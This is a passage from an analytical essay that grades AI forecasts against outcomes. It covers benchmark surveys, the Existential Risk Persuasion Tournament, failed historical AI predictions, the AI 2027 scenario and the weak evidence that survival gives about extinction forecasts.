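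The FrontierMath forecast was exactly right in large part because OpenAI announced its o3 model, with a score of 24%, while the survey was still open. AI Digest (2025) found that the median forecast from people who answered before the announcement was already too low by the end of 2024, a year before the deadline. If the survey had closed a few weeks earlier, this group would have underestimated progress as much as everybody else.

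Respondents who expected human-level AI (HLMI) by 2030 predicted higher benchmark scores than those with later dates, but the two groups were about equally accurate. The later group did slightly better, by an amount that could easily be chance. Some people with late dates expect benchmark scores to rise quickly but doubt that the scores mean much, so accurate score forecasts can't settle their disagreement with people who expect HLMI sooner.

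The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for help with weapons such as biological ones. Epoch AI counted all three as having happened, which gives the medians an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Earlier in 2025, AI Digest had expected to leave the weapons question unresolved because OpenAI had changed its rating system. Without that question, the average is 0.14, clearly better than always saying 50%. With so few questions, how one of them is resolved can determine whether a group appears to have any skill.

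### What the XPT's first results show

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament lets us compare forecasters' near-term accuracy with their views on long-term risk. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved. The table, from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what AI later achieved.

| AI result | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
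|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general and professional knowledge | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Experts came closer than superforecasters on all four AI questions, although they too were surprised. In climate technology, experts again expected faster progress than superforecasters did, but this made their forecasts less accurate. The median superforecaster thought that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and the median climate expert said $3.50. It cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and experts expected 0.60 million. The true figure was 0.01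 million.

Across all the resolved questions, experts answering in their own field and superforecasters were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. Those rules benefited from the choice of questions, many of which concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that move slowly. The "no change" rule would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual. The median may have been slightly more accurate than the "no change" rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

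When the Forecasting Research Institute compared people's accuracy scores on these near-term questions with their estimates of various catastrophes by 2100, all the correlations were close to zero. The near-term record therefore doesn't favor either those who worry about extinction or those who dismiss it.

The result can't rule out a moderate relationship, because scores based on 38 questions depend a lot on luck. If true skill had a correlation of 0.3 with concern about AI, but only a fifth of the variation in scores reflected skill, the expected correlation between scores and concern would be 0.3 × √0.2, or about 0.13. With 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations of that size. Few of the 38 questions were about AI, so there is even less evidence on whether people who understood AI better were more or less worried.

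### Bold forecasts that failed

The recent record favors people who expected rapid progress, but such forecasts have a long history of failure. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. A computer beat the champion in 1997, and AI took almost another 30 years to produce its famous theorems. In 1965 Simon wrote that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within 20 years. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, expected researchers to solve most of the problem of artificial intelligence within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted him as saying it would take three to eight years, though he later disputed the quotation.

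Simon and Newell's ideas about what computers would eventually do look impressive now, but they failed as forecasts because the predicted dates were wrong. Almost any early enthusiast can seem to have been right if the dates are ignored.

Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012). More than a third of the forecasters, both early and recent, expected it about 15 to 25 years after they wrote. Someone who had said "within 20 years" every year since 1957 would have 50 expired forecasts by the end of 2026. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, that person's first 53 forecasts would have been wrong and the later ones right. The failed predictions in the collection still count as misses, but it isn't a random sample, since people with striking predictions are more likely to publish them.

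More recent failures are easy to find. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies today's AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Five years later they were still hiring radiologists. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that tracks well-known public predictions, counts this as one of four misses among the five forecasts it had settled by September. The other misses were:

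- Dario Amodei of Anthropic, on AI writing 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk, on AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman of OpenAI, on AI agents joining the workforce in 2025

The one success was a prediction that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

Todd judges company leaders less harshly. He finds that they were only a little too optimistic, and that a reader who had expected their six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done pretty well. Both assessments can be right, because a prediction that comes true six months late is a complete miss by the ledger's standard and a near miss by Todd's. Altman said only that agents "may" join the workforce, which nobody can properly score without a probability. The ledger's 20% success rate comes from five predictions that its editors chose for their prominence, so it is weak evidence about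 bold forecasts in general.

A bold forecast with many parts is a better test. *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research within a few years, included checkable numbers for 2025. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimate that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, meaning a year of predicted progress took about a year and a half. With more data in July, they raised this to about 75%. The grade depends on how they combine the predictions. Averaging over categories gives 58% to 66%, while the individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

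They graded their own work, but the result was unfavorable to them: the scenario was too fast on most of what they could measure. It was too slow on revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when according to Todd, Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. LEAP's median forecast for FrontierMath was much further off than the scenario, and it was too slow. Its experts expected AI to take more than five years to reach 75%, but it took little more than one. That is one of the panel's worst misses, though, and a fair comparison would need both sides to forecast the same list of questions.

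### Famous outsiders in science

People who defend minority views often cite cases from the history of science. In 1912 the meteorologist Alfred Wegener proposed that the continents had drifted apart. Most geologists rejected the idea until the 1960s, when evidence from the ocean floor persuaded them. In the early 1980s the Australian doctors Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium causes most stomach ulcers, while most specialists blamed acid and stress. Marshall drank a culture of the bacterium to support the claim. He and Warren won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

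Both stories are true, but they are famous because the outsiders were right. Other outsiders in the same fields were wrong. The geologist Samuel Warren Carey defended continental drift when it was unpopular, then spent decades arguing that the continents had separated because the Earth was expanding. Measurements have since ruled that out. Peter Duesberg, a distinguished virologist, argued from 1987 that HIV doesn't cause AIDS, and was wrong. Someone who always backed respected scientists with unpopular theories would have backed all of them, including Carey on both theories. The climate scientist who expected very little warming in 1995 was also wrong.

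To count fairly how often minority views turn out to be right, we would start from a list made at the time, such as every theory that a leading geology textbook of 1930 mentioned and rejected, and follow each one to the present. I would not expect a large share to have succeeded, but without such a list we have no success rate to apply to AI.

The majority also had better reasons for doubt than popular accounts suggest. Wegener was right that continents move, but he overestimated their speed by a factor of about 100 and proposed forces far too weak to move them. Doctors accepted the bacterial theory of ulcers within little more than a decade because they could give patients antibiotics and see whether the ulcers came back. We can't learn from either case how to treat a minority whose main claim nobody can test for decades.

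### How few independent tests there have been

Four XPT questions, three FrontierMath dates, LiveCodeBench Pro, METR's time horizon and two Millennium problems favor the people who expected fast progress, mostly for the same reason. General-purpose models became much better at reasoning between 2024 and 2026. A forecaster who guessed that correctly would have done well on nearly all of these questions, so together they are weaker evidence than their number suggests.

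How strongly the XPT's four AI results favor the experts' view of AI depends on whether the results are independent. Dividing the experts' probabilities by the superforecasters' gives ratios of about 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7. If the results were independent, we could multiply these ratios, and the evidence would favor the experts' view by about 65 to 1. If they all reflected the same event, the evidence would be closer to a typical single ratio, about 3 to 1. The correct ratio is probably closer to 3 to 1 than to 65 to 1.

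When tests are correlated, each additional one adds little information, as with experts whose errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.8, four benchmarks provide about as much information as 1.2 independent tests, and a hundred provide only about as much as 1.25. Results from other periods and subjects are therefore more useful than more benchmarks from the same two years.

Those results are mixed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in the 2016 ESPAI, the survey's first round, about six years later and concluded that the experts' overall sense of the pace had been "just right." Open Philanthropy's analysis of a Metaculus tournament on AI found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers and, to a lesser extent, the economic measures. Together with the XPT's climate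 questions, this suggests that people who expect fast progress have been better at predicting results on tests of AI's abilities in recent years, but are not better forecasters in general.

None of this can test a forecast of extinction. Anyone who checks such a forecast will find that extinction hasn't happened yet, because otherwise nobody would be left to check, and its absence so far is very weak evidence about which forecast is better. Suppose that in 2023 one person gave AI a 20% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and another gave it 1%, and that both spread the risk evenly over the years. The first forecast implies about a 1.1% chance of extinction by the end of 2026, and the second about 0.05%. Surviving until then shifts the odds between the two forecasts by only about 1%, and by even less if the first person expected most of the danger to come later.

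Fast progress doesn't show that people who warn of extinction from AI are right. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of it, as saying that for three decades people had named an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. If so, they deserve credit for choosing a test in advance. But the proof tests a claim about what AI can do, not whether such an AI would try to harm people or whether they could stop it. The participants in the 2023 adversarial collaboration had said beforehand that AI solving new mathematical problems would hardly change their estimates of the risk.

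The next large batch of XPT questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that AGI exists. In 2022, experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. These results will test forecasts made eight years ahead instead of two or three. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to check again whether the more accurate forecasters hold different views about extinction.
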